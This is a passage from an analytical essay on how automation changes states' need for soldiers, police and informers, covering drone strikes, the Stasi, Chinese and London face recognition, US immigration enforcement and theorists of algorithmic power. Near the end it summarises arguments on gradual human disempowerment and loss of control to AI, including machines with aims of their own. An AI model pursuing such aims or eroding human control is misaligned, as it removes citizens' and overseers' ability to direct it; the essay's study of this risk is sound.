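James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran the main experiments on drones, reported in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and a later book. They described possible military operations to Americans and varied the weapons and the purpose. People were more willing to support force when it involved drones rather than ground troops, although the purpose also mattered. This is the direction Chamayou predicted, but comparing drones with ground troops doesn't isolate what is new about drones, because a government that wants to avoid sending troops can usually send crewed aircraft.

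The 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues covers many more countries and later technology. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January, a thousand each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to suggesting targets for air strikes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

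The fully automatic system got the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). People in every country preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, with the smallest gaps in China and Taiwan. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so two people in the same country typically disagreed far more than the average Chinese and average German respondents did.

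Support in the survey also varied with people's other beliefs. Support for military uses rose by 0.45 points for each extra point in how beneficial people thought AI was in general, and by 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force. People who thought AI more dangerous were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 per point, perhaps because they didn't want to leave a dangerous technology to their enemies. The belief that machines must never make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support across the six uses taken together, but it was associated with lower support for the fully automatic weapon.

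Respondents were judging tools rather than wars, and none of the questions mentioned casualties. Someone can approve of software that picks targets and still oppose the war it is used in. But the survey does offer some evidence on whether moral objections could replace the fear of losses if that fear faded. Moral objections might do so for weapons with no human in the loop, at least in some countries. For decision-support systems and remotely operated weapons, which armies use far more, there is little sign of objections strong enough to worry a politician. The question about the automatic weapon also described a defensive system, and a weapon that sought out people to attack might well have received less support.

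### What cheaper wars might look like

Gartzke's main argument is about violence itself and starts from a puzzle in the theory of war. Nearly every war ends in a settlement, so both sides would gain by agreeing to that settlement at the start, without fighting. They often fail to because neither knows how strong or determined the other is, and each has a reason to bluff. Fighting gradually reveals each side's strength and determination. A country that keeps sending its young people to die shows that it cares a great deal about the outcome.

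Gartzke expects wars with fewer soldiers to start more often, because they put fewer lives at risk. He also expects them to last longer and settle less, because a country that sends machines doesn't show how much it is willing to sacrifice. The weaker side has no reason to give up when it suspects that its opponent doesn't care enough to risk anyone. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which weeks of one-sided bombing failed to make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. Low-level attacks by drones and missiles could become almost continuous between rivals, with a constant risk that one of the attacks escalates.

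His gloomiest prediction is that fighting with machines may lead to attacks on civilians. A side that can't find any soldiers to kill has to surrender or hurt someone else, and may attack the other country's cities or allies. A country that fights with machines also shows that it is sensitive to losses, which makes such attacks look promising. President Clinton withdrew American troops from Somalia after the warlord Muhammad Farah Aidid's forces killed 18 of them in 1993. The stronger side may also be tempted to attack civilians. Britain and the United States invested in bombers before the Second World War partly to avoid another war in the trenches, but found that they could not hit factories reliably and ended up bombing cities.

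Military occupation could also come back. Controlling a hostile population takes many soldiers, and Gartzke thinks the expense helped end colonial empires. Cheap patrol robots would reduce that expense. Cheaper occupation would be bad for weak countries, whatever its effect on the politics of strong ones.

Gartzke's argument is careful, but it relies on historical illustrations and includes no statistical test. So far, the war in Ukraine poorly fits its picture of machines fighting machines. Both sides use enormous numbers of drones and have lost enormous numbers of soldiers, partly because of the drones. The argument fits one-sided campaigns better, such as American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the stronger side could operate for years at almost no risk.

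In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian, a former artilleryman, disputes the first step, that automation makes war cheaper. He points out that machines cost money too, so if a robot army is better than a human one but more expensive, a government that cares about its budget might fight less often. Assuming that half of those who die in wars are civilians, he estimates that robots would increase total deaths only if governments regarded losing soldiers as worse than losing equivalent machines by more than a third of the entire cost of a war. He concludes that the effect could go either way, and would probably be better in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions. That seems a reasonable guess, though the cheap drones of recent years make an expensive robot army less likely. He also suggests that countries can settle a clash more easily when it has destroyed only equipment,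 since one can pay for a machine but not for a life.

Bogosian's other objection is more damaging to campaigns against autonomous weapons. If leaders fight more when their soldiers are safe, remotely operated vehicles have the same effect as autonomous ones, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not change that. He is right as far as voters' fear of losses is concerned. The drones over Libya had pilots, as did the American drones Chamayou wrote about, so a treaty requiring a human in the loop for every shot would not have made Congress any more likely to vote.

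Autonomy affects the bargain over rights more than remote control does, because remote control saves lives without saving much labour. According to the review in *Society and Space*, a drone crew of six or seven works with more than 190 other people at any time. A state that fights this way still has to recruit, pay and keep the loyalty of a large workforce, though this workforce is more specialised than an infantry division and probably easier to satisfy with money. Software that flew the aircraft, analysed the video and chose the targets would let the state dismiss many of these workers. Voters would notice very little change, since nobody from their side had been in danger before.

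## Whether automated surveillance needs fewer people

Watching people usually takes more labour than using force on them. Police can arrest a dissident in an hour, but to learn what he is planning they may have to follow him for months, read his letters and persuade his friends to talk. If machines can do this work, a state could dismiss most of its watchers and still know as much as before. Its rulers would also no longer depend on what those watchers chose to report.

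### What it took to watch East Germany

The best-documented case is the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, because most of its files survived. It employed about 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population, according to The Diplomat (2024). Estimates of the number of informers differ. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* puts the number active in 1989 at about 174,200. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised that figure to 189,000 and counted 620,000 over the life of the state. Using his figure of 189,000, the Stasi had 280,000 officers and informers in a country of 16 million, or one for every 57 inhabitants.

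Following one person around the clock takes nine officers if three work each eight-hour shift, and more to cover days off. The Stasi's entire full-time staff could have followed about 10,000 people this way if they had done nothing else. Using an informer took far less staff time, since he might already be a regular visitor to the dissident's home. But an officer still had to recruit him, meet him in secret, write down what he said and compare it with other reports.

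Informers could also usually refuse or quit without consequences, according to Chronik der Wende. An informer could end the arrangement by telling someone about it, because he was no use once his friends knew. Those who carried on could leave out a friend's name, invent a plot to please their officer or report a rival out of spite. Similarly, a local constable may warn a neighbour about a raid or take a bribe to lose a file.

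This form of the agency problem is especially hard for a ruler to solve because the people who mislead him are also his source of information. It also occurs at the top of the police. In 2022 a Chinese court gave Sun Lijun, a former deputy minister of public security, a suspended death sentence for bribery and other crimes, and the Communist Party accused him of building a faction inside the police.

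Mass informing also damages the economy. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties with more and fewer informers. They found that people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less, years after the Stasi had gone. A dictator who wants growth therefore has a reason to look for another method.

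### What cameras and data are supposed to change

A mobile network has to record roughly where every phone is in order to connect calls. Face-recognition software can look for thousands of people at once, and nobody can bribe it to ignore someone. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance "relies less on human agents" than the Stasi's methods did. Digital surveillance therefore spares a dictator the cost of a large secret police and the danger that its officers will turn on him.

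Automated surveillance can require very few people, as officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou showed in June 2022. Customers of several rural banks had lost access to their savings and planned to protest in the city. During the pandemic, everyone in China carried a health code on their phone, and a red code barred its holder from trains and public buildings. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red without a medical reason. Stopping that many travellers would once have required police at every station. But the depositors quickly worked out what had happened, and their loud complaints online led the city to punish five officials.

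Xu also explains why better information might make a government less generous. Suppose a country has a few radicals, who will organise protests whatever the government does, and many moderates, who will join only if they are unhappy enough. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to spend on welfare for everyone to keep the moderates at home. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than paying for that welfare. Citizens would then lose some of the bargaining power that anonymity gave them, even if the state still needed their taxes and labour.

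The same technology helps the opposition to organise, but Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu concluded in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) that the government benefits more and commits more abuses as a result. In their formal model, an opposition group decides how hard to organise, a government decides how hard to prevent it, and better technology makes both efforts more effective. Roughly, a government that faces better-organised opponents has more reason to break them up early, while opponents who expect this have less reason to organise. The model treats the government as a single actor, however, so it assumes that everyone in the security apparatus follows orders and doesn't account for problems such as police bribery.

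### Chinese evidence on police and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) carried out the most direct test in *AI-tocracy*. They collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those in which police and other security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. One 2018 contract required a system covering at least 30 million people. They matched the contracts with 9,267 news reports of unrest.

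Local governments bought more face recognition technology and more cameras in the three months after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) increased face recognition purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy most are the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They identified the weather conditions that tended to go with unrest, and found that those conditions had less effect in places that already owned a lot of face recognition. One standard deviation more face recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in face recognition and cameras together reduced it by more than half. Face recognition bought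 by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no measurable difference, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run cities having both more technology and less protest.

Cameras without the software had no measurable effect either. The study doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that somebody has to watch the footage. In a city with 60,000 cameras and 200 control room staff, each person would have 300 cameras to watch. If this explanation is right, the software did work that the police could never have afforded to hire people for, and it made none of their existing staff redundant.

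The study also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs, presumably to handle what the software found. This is the best available evidence that the technology replaces police officers. But the fall was small, about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly six recruits a year in a prefecture that hires 59 on average. It is only weakly statistically significant, and a fall in recruitment doesn't necessarily mean a smaller force.

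Only about a quarter of the events counted as "unrest" in the study were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Xu studied an earlier generation of technology and found that the state spent more on its security forces after automating. In the early 2000s the Ministry of Public Security began to build the Golden Shield, a network that linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. By the end of 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase and some 280 had not. In counties with the system, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12% relative to other counties, depending on the statistical method. The cost of the system can't explain the increase, because the central government paid most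 of it and the spending figures exclude it.

The second phase added street cameras, which the ministry tried out in 660 counties and urban districts. These places had almost twice as many political prisoners as they would otherwise have had. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase, as the theory about radicals and moderates predicts.

An example from Xu's research shows why automation might increase the need for police. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints about local officials to higher authorities) bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home town, and they sent officers to stop him. No one had to watch his house any more. But before the system existed, the police might never have heard about the trip, and would then have sent no one. By making such trips easier to detect, the system gave the police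 more people to detain.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Xu's spending data end in 2007, well before modern face recognition, and a police budget can grow while recruitment falls. The need for arrests may also decline after a few years. By 2017 the counties with the new cameras were detaining no more activists than the rest. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

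### Sixteen million informers

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks accounts of Chinese surveillance overemphasise machines. WBUR (2024), introducing an interview about his book *The Sentinel State*, cites his figure of 16 million citizens who inform on others. That is about 1.1% of the population, compared with about 1.2% for the Stasi's informers in East Germany. By this measure, thirty years of computing have barely reduced the share of people a state uses as informers. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since many Chinese informers are probably less active than a Stasi informer with a regular handler. But the Chinese count also leaves out more specialised informers whom the police recruit, according to China Leadership Monitor.

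Pei estimates that China's political police have about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat. If the force were as large as the Stasi relative to population, it would have 8.4 million. Technology may explain some of the gap, but Pei mainly attributes it to China spreading the work among ordinary police, local officials and volunteers. Few of these people count as secret police, and most have other jobs.

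Pei considers "labor and organization" the backbone of the system, and says technology has many blind spots. The authorities keep lists of "Key Individuals", including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. A phone signal shows only where the phone is, and its owner may have left it at home, so a local official or informer has to go and check. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen similarly describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Cities divide neighbourhoods into small grids, each with a worker who knows the residents and reports through an app.

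Some writers expect surveillance to save labour also by making people police themselves, and there is evidence that it does, though the effect seems to wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that monitoring made Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they watched one another. They complied less as they got used to it and learned what they could get away with. A government that wants to keep up the effect needs police to punish somebody now and then.

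China's large number of informers doesn't prove that the state still needs them all. The Communist Party has organised volunteers since the 1950s and may keep them out of habit, or because taking part binds them to the party. But the Chinese government has had more money, data and freedom from legal restraint than almost any other, and it has not yet tried to do without them.

### A thousand false alarms

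Automated surveillance also needs people to check its alarms, because the software makes errors. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. The software catches 99% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Even software with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when very few of the people it scans are wanted.

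The state can pay people to check the alarms. If two officers spend ten minutes on each one, checking them all takes about 370 hours of their combined time. An officer who looked at each of the million faces for five seconds would need almost 1,400 hours, and would be unlikely to remember a hundred photographs. The software therefore saves labour even if only 9% of its alarms are correct. But the number of false alarms grows with the number of faces scanned, so a country that scanned 100 million faces a day would have to check 100,000 innocent people each day, however few criminals it was looking for.

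It can also make the software stricter. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 90 of the 100 wanted people but wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000. There would be about 10 false alarms, and 90% of all alarms would be right. The police would have little checking to do but would miss nine more wanted people.

The remaining possibility, acting on every alarm without checking, needs the fewest people and does the most harm. A democracy would face lawsuits and angry voters if it detained ten innocent people for every guilty one, but a dictatorship may not mind detaining innocent people, particularly if it wants to frighten a whole population.

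### Police recruitment in Xinjiang

China's government has taken automated surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, the western region where, by most outside estimates, it has detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint records, phone data and officials' notes to flag people as suspicious. If data systems replaced police, the effect should have been visible there.

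Xinjiang's regional government instead hired many more security staff. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy towards minorities, counted official job advertisements and found more than 90,000 new security posts in about a year from August 2016, many times the usual number. Most were for low-paid assistants, many of whom worked in new police stations a few hundred metres apart. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay with Muslim families and report on them. The study by Beraja and colleagues is a poor guide to Xinjiang because its main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which signed almost 40% of the region's security contracts for AI.

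The data system created much of the work. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the app assigned officials people to investigate and forms to fill in, then scored the officials on how well they did these tasks. A policeman in 1980s Leipzig could say that he had noticed nothing odd about his neighbour, but an official in Xinjiang had to explain why he had not dealt with an alert that his superiors could see. Automation therefore made it harder for officials to shirk, even though the state employed more of them. Headcounts don't measure this effect, which may matter more to a ruler than the wage bill.

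Leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 suggest that officials did little checking. In one week of June 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training and criminally detained another 706, together two thirds of the total. An officer can easily check a face match by asking for an identity card, but no document can prove that a person isn't a future extremist. An official who wanted to clear a suspect therefore had no evidence to cite and would be taking a risk himself.

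### Face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police has used live face recognition more than any other British force. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street and wait nearby for the software to alert them to a match with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. It reported 2,077 alerts, of which only 10 were false.

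On those figures, more than 99% of alerts were right, compared with 9% in the example above. The false alarm rate was about 300 times lower, partly because the police used a strict setting. The example therefore shows that badly chosen settings and very large scans can produce mostly false alarms, but it doesn't show that face recognition can't work. The police figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, though ten cases are too few to conclude much from.

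The force presents the technology as a way to do more with fewer officers. In July 2025 it announced that it would use the vans up to ten times a week instead of four, while cutting 1,400 officers and 300 other staff to save money. The software didn't replace particular people, but it helps the force cope with fewer staff. A pilot scheme that began in Croydon that autumn fixed cameras to street furniture instead of using a van, though officers still have to be nearby to make the stops.

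Human review sometimes fails to catch the software's mistakes. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime volunteer, after facial recognition software mistook him for someone else. They kept him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. He and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public regulator, joined the case in August 2025 and argued that the force's policy broke human rights law because it set too few limits on where and when officers could use the cameras. An appeal court had criticised South Wales Police for much the same reason in 2020.

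British police also use software to compare photographs of suspects with millions of custody pictures. Home Office tests published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Police chiefs had earlier ordered a stricter setting that reduced the bias, but they reversed the order after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The looser setting gave police more leads, but also more mistakes and more matches to check. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, asked the Home Office for an urgent explanation.

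### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration enforcement has automated and hired at the same time. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. By January 2026 the agency said it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. Congress had given it a very large budget for arrests and detention, and software that finds more people to arrest is more useful to an agency with more officers to send.

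Where software did replace human judgement, the results were mixed at best. NBC News reported in January 2026 that ICE had used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience, who could take a shorter course. The tool picked people because their CVs contained the word "officer", and some recruits reached field offices without proper training before anyone noticed the mistake.

ICE agents also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a face with government photographs and returns a name and immigration status. It replaces a slower check of documents and databases, often by someone in an office. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE officials said that agents could treat a match as definitive and ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. If so, the agent has no reason to check the match. In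 January 2026, Illinois and Chicago challenged the use of the app in a lawsuit. That month, the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems showed that ICE had not finished assessing the app's effects, months after agents started using it.

The Supreme Court has made such quick checks more important. In September 2025 it allowed immigration agents to resume street stops in Los Angeles that a lower court had restricted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that citizens and legal residents would be free to go after a brief encounter. His reasoning depends on agents quickly and correctly identifying who is a citizen, although the case wasn't about the app.

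A trial in Boston that summer showed that when people carry out surveillance, they can later testify about it. University teachers had sued the government for trying to deport foreign students and academics over their pro-Palestinian views. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that his office had moved analysts from other duties to look into protesters. The analysts started from a list of more than 5,000 names, most from an anonymous website, and wrote roughly 100 to 200 reports. In September Judge William Young ruled that the policy violated the right to free speech, relying partly on such testimony.

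The analysts had time to write only a limited number of reports, but a language model could draft 5,000 in a day. Such uses are why domestic surveillance became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026. A court could still demand the model's records, but it would have fewer people like Hatch to question.

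## Writers on the digital state and algorithmic power

Most of the arguments so far treat machines as substitutes for staff. Writers on the digital state think machines also change what a state can do to people and who, if anyone, directs it. They disagree about whether the danger is a government that can make everybody obey or a system that nobody controls.

### Susskind's locked doors

In *Future Politics* (2018), Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, divides the power that comes from technology into force, scrutiny and perception-control. Force limits what people can do, as when a self-driving car will not exceed the speed limit. Scrutiny gathers information about people, who tend to behave themselves when they know someone is watching. Perception-control filters what they see and hear, for example through news feeds and search results.

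Susskind's argument about force starts from the fact that people can break ordinary laws, as when a driver speeds and risks a fine. In the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, an essay on the same themes, he borrows an analogy from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. An ordinary law is like a door with "do not enter" written on it, while a rule built into a machine is like a locked door. The machine can also change the rule by the hour, or set a different speed limit for each passenger. Since people will do more and more through machines, Susskind concludes that whoever writes the code will decide what everyone else can do.

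The book's sixth chapter, "Force", applies this to the state. Wavell Room's *Future Politics*, a review for military readers, notes that the chapter covers the automation and privatisation of military work as well as the ways a state enforces its laws. Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind* quotes two of his worries about force: that private companies will be able to use it, and that there will be "autonomous digital systems without human oversight and control". A locked door doesn't need a guard, so a state with enough similar automatic controls would need fewer people to enforce its laws and would have less reason to fear that they might refuse.

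Suppose a government imposes a curfew on a city of a million, and 5% of the residents ignore it. If 2,000 officers are on duty and each can deal with five people a night, they catch 10,000 and the other 40,000 get away with it. The officers also choose whom to catch. Now suppose trains, cars and the doors of apartment buildings stop working for residents at ten o'clock. Few people get out, so officers have little opportunity to let anyone off.

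Theorists of obedience from La Boétie to Sharp assumed that citizens could always disobey if they were willing to accept the consequences. Doors that automatically identify people and lock them out would remove that option. In 1960, black students in the American South sat down at lunch counters that served only whites, and the arrests that followed helped to turn opinion against segregation. If such doors had kept the students out, they could not have sat down, and the public would have seen no arrests.

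Rogan (2019), in *How to survive in a world run by machines*, doubts that the threat to liberty is as unprecedented as Susskind thinks. Max Weber was lamenting the spread of bureaucracy a century ago, and a car that prevents speeding could be a continuation of that trend. That seems fair about speeding, but less so about force, because Weber's bureaucracy depended on clerks and policemen, and a government had to keep enough of them willing to carry out its orders. Legislators can also choose to leave people able to break a rule. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that responds to the speed limit, but drivers can override it.

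### The supercharged state

Susskind's tenth chapter is about freedom under the "supercharged state", his term for a government that these technologies have made far more powerful. According to a review in E-International Relations, he expects civil disobedience in such a state to take the form of hacking, and thinks hackers will need rules about when it is justified to keep it from becoming mere crime. Hacking would be a poor replacement for a sit-in because it shows a government only that somebody opposes it. A sit-in takes many people and no training, so the government also learns roughly how many people are opposed.

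Susskind calls his answer digital republicanism. He told Digital Trends that a republican objects to having any king, not just a bad one. By that standard, a government that uses its automated police well still has to show that somebody could stop it from misusing them.

He proposes more transparency and a new separation of powers, so that no single body controls too much of the technology. In the Carnegie Council interview *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he also discusses algorithmic audits, in which a trusted outsider inspects a system and certifies that it meets some standard without publishing how it works. Such an audit would suit an intelligence service better than full openness. In an essay for the Berggruen Institute, he goes further and argues that public administration should not use systems whose decisions nobody can explain. This rule would severely limit police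 use of modern face recognition, which relies on neural networks, because even their designers can't fully explain why they matched two particular faces.

Susskind says less about why a government would accept such limits. The reviewer for E-International Relations complains that Susskind leaves out relations between states. A defence minister who believes that the faster side wins wars will not readily divide control of drones among several bodies or wait for an audit.

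### Danaher on decisions that citizens can't follow

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, asked in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) whether government by algorithm could be illegitimate even if it worked well. "Algocracy" is a term for systems in which algorithms organise and limit what people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in making it and can follow the reasons for it.
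2. Officials will come to rely on algorithms that give better results than people do.
3. People often can't follow how the best algorithms work, and so have little to contribute.
4. Public decisions may therefore improve and lose legitimacy at the same time.

Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts, in which a group that knows best seems entitled to decide for everyone. Danaher focused on systems that are too complicated to understand, rather than those that officials merely keep hidden. In national security, systems are often both secret and too complicated to understand, which the American law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box".

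The argument matters for force and surveillance because it covers well-meaning democracies as well as dictatorships. Suppose the police detain a man because software with an excellent record has predicted that he will plant a bomb. If he asks why, the police can tell him only that the software's past predictions have been accurate. He can't point to a fact that the software got wrong, and a member of parliament who asks on his behalf will learn no more.

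The first premise may be too strict. English juries send people to prison for life without giving reasons, and few citizens consider their verdicts illegitimate. But jurors are citizens, so a jury trial allows public participation, which an opaque algorithm does not, even though the public can't follow the reasoning in either case.

Danaher considered several remedies, including bans, human review, better tools for watching the authorities, and closer partnership between people and algorithms. He thought none was likely to succeed without giving up other things people value. Susskind is more hopeful that lawmakers can understand these systems. He told Borek, in *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*, that they don't have to be engineers and that "a decent grasp" of how a system works is enough. Which of them is right depends on the decision. A parliament can decide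 whether the police should use face recognition if it knows the error rates and the costs, but a court deciding whether to jail someone needs reasons that apply to that person.

### Rouvroy and Berns on profiles

In a 2013 article, the Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns described what they called algorithmic governmentality. They took "governmentality" from Michel Foucault, who used it for the ways authorities shape people's conduct, often without giving orders. In the algorithmic kind, a system collects large amounts of data, searches it for correlations, and uses them to anticipate what people will do and influence it in advance.

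On this view, older governments had to address people. A policeman who gives an order or makes a threat also gives the other person a chance to argue, explain or refuse. Algorithmic government works with scraps of data that capture less than a whole person, and with profiles that cover many people. It can prevent an unwanted act by changing people's surroundings, without having to speak to anyone. Rouvroy and Berns concluded that people lose the chance to object. People also have trouble acting together, because those who share a profile don't know that they share it.

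If this is right, automated surveillance should provoke less resistance than police do, which would make it even more attractive to a ruler. The Chinese cases fit the theory only partly. In Zhengzhou, red health codes stopped bank depositors from travelling, and no policeman had to speak to them, but the depositors soon compared their experiences and complained. In Xinjiang, the data system sent policemen to people's doors, and the authorities hardly tried to hide the surveillance. The theory applies better to less visible measures. Someone who never gets a visa or a security clearance may never find out that a profile was the reason.

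### Rule by Nobody, and the state as a machine

In her New York Review of Books essay, Arendt worried about one man with a pushbutton and an army of robots, but she also described the opposite danger, a fully developed bureaucracy in which "there is nobody left with whom one could argue". She called this rule by Nobody. Popova's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* quotes Arendt's reasoning from the later book version. If tyranny is government that doesn't have to give an account of itself, Arendt argued, then rule by Nobody is the worst tyranny, because no one is left who could even be asked for one. In Bovens's terms, there may be a forum to ask questions but no actor to answer them.

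Arendt thought that rule by Nobody, her term for bureaucracy, made violence more attractive. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* connects this with the student protests of the 1960s, which attacked "the System" because the students could not find a person to blame. Ela Kušar argues that rule by Nobody thrives in an era of technological advance. That is plausible, but Arendt was describing offices full of people, so her example also counts against the idea that human involvement guarantees that someone will answer for a decision. Still, a clerk with a conscience or a grudge may tell a newspaper how the office reached its decision.

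In *The Handover* (2023), the British political theorist David Runciman argued that societies began handing decisions to artificial agents, namely states and companies, centuries before computers. He built on Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man, with officials for joints and reward and punishment for nerves. States and companies outlive the people in them, borrow money that later generations repay, and do things that no member would do alone. Runciman concluded that much now depends on how these older agents combine with AI.

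His argument is a useful correction to the hope that a state made of people will behave humanely. The police battalion at Józefów was made of people, and nearly all of them did what the state required. Still, Hobbes compared the state to an artificial man with officials as its joints, and such a state cannot act if its officials refuse. A state could remove that weakness by replacing enough of them with software.

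### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this possibility into a general argument about why states serve people at all:

1. Citizens influence a state explicitly, by voting for example, and implicitly, because it needs their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. The implicit influence may be the more important of the two.
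3. AI could do much of the work for which states now need people.
4. States will have strong incentives to use it.
5. States will therefore drift away from what their citizens want, even if elections continue.

The security apparatus gives citizens implicit influence in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand by while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that "even totalitarian states at least need human agents to staff their security apparatus". Automation would weaken both kinds of influence, and better surveillance would let the state stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

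The same reasoning applies to taxes and law. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its people or keep them content, like a rentier state. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need their own AI to use them.

This can happen without anyone planning it, unlike the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Each government automates because its rivals do, because software is cheaper than officials, or because it wants more control. AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't take bribes, build up power of their own or disobey on grounds of conscience. A ruler would want all three qualities, and citizens would want at least the first. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the milder one, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but voters gradually lose the ability to change anything important.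 In the harsher one, the state comes to treat people as a nuisance to manage.

They also expect some obvious remedies to backfire. If AI takes most people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but it would leave citizens entirely dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The historical evidence for the second premise is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education before the countries became democracies. Singapore has educated its people at least as well, but one party has governed it since 1959. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Agustina Paglayan for the view that states provide schools because they depend on their citizens. But in her 2022 article *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America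 often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict in order to teach obedience. A state that needs people may treat them well, but it may also put more effort into controlling them.

### A ruler with too much control, or nobody in control

Susskind told the Carnegie Council that owners and operators ultimately control their algorithms, even when they don't understand how the algorithms work. On this view, citizens should worry about who the owners are and what limits them. Danaher, Rouvroy and Berns worry more about decisions that no one can explain or contest, while Arendt worried about both dangers.

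Kulveit and colleagues also describe both outcomes, and in their account governments that automate partly to gain control can end up losing it. Politicians come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, until they no longer direct the system they preside over. This loss of control is less certain than the initial gain. If the machines obey, a ruler who doesn't need the citizens can still give orders, and the result is an ordinary dictatorship with better technology. The state would stop serving any human only if the machines had aims of their own, rulers couldn't understand what they were approving, or rulers who tried to interfere lost out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on the last two conditions.

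The two dangers need different safeguards. Splitting control among several bodies helps guard against a would-be dictator, but could make it even harder to identify who is responsible for a decision. Putting one minister in charge of every armed drone would tell parliament whom to question, but would also give that minister sole control of an armed force.

These writers also disagree about whether states or companies will gain more. Susskind, in an essay for the Berggruen Institute, writes that putting laws into code strengthens both the state and the companies that write the code, since they can add rules of their own. The Wavell Room reviewers took him to mean that firms such as Facebook were already gaining more political power than states, and wondered how a national army would operate if states no longer dominated. Rogan replies that large companies are a familiar problem and that ordinary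 competition law could deal with much of it. Clara Hendrickson, in a review of the book excerpted on Book Marks, warns against accepting that technology companies are more than businesses, because they enjoy presenting themselves as indispensable to civic life.

States have a clearer advantage in force than in perception-control. Facebook, for example, can close a user's account but can't imprison the user. A company that supplies the software for an army's drones is in a stronger position relative to the state than one that runs a social network, though the state can still prosecute its managers, cancel its contracts or take it over. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and political power to reinforce each other, as companies use their profits to shape policy and then profit from it.

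### The case for less discretion

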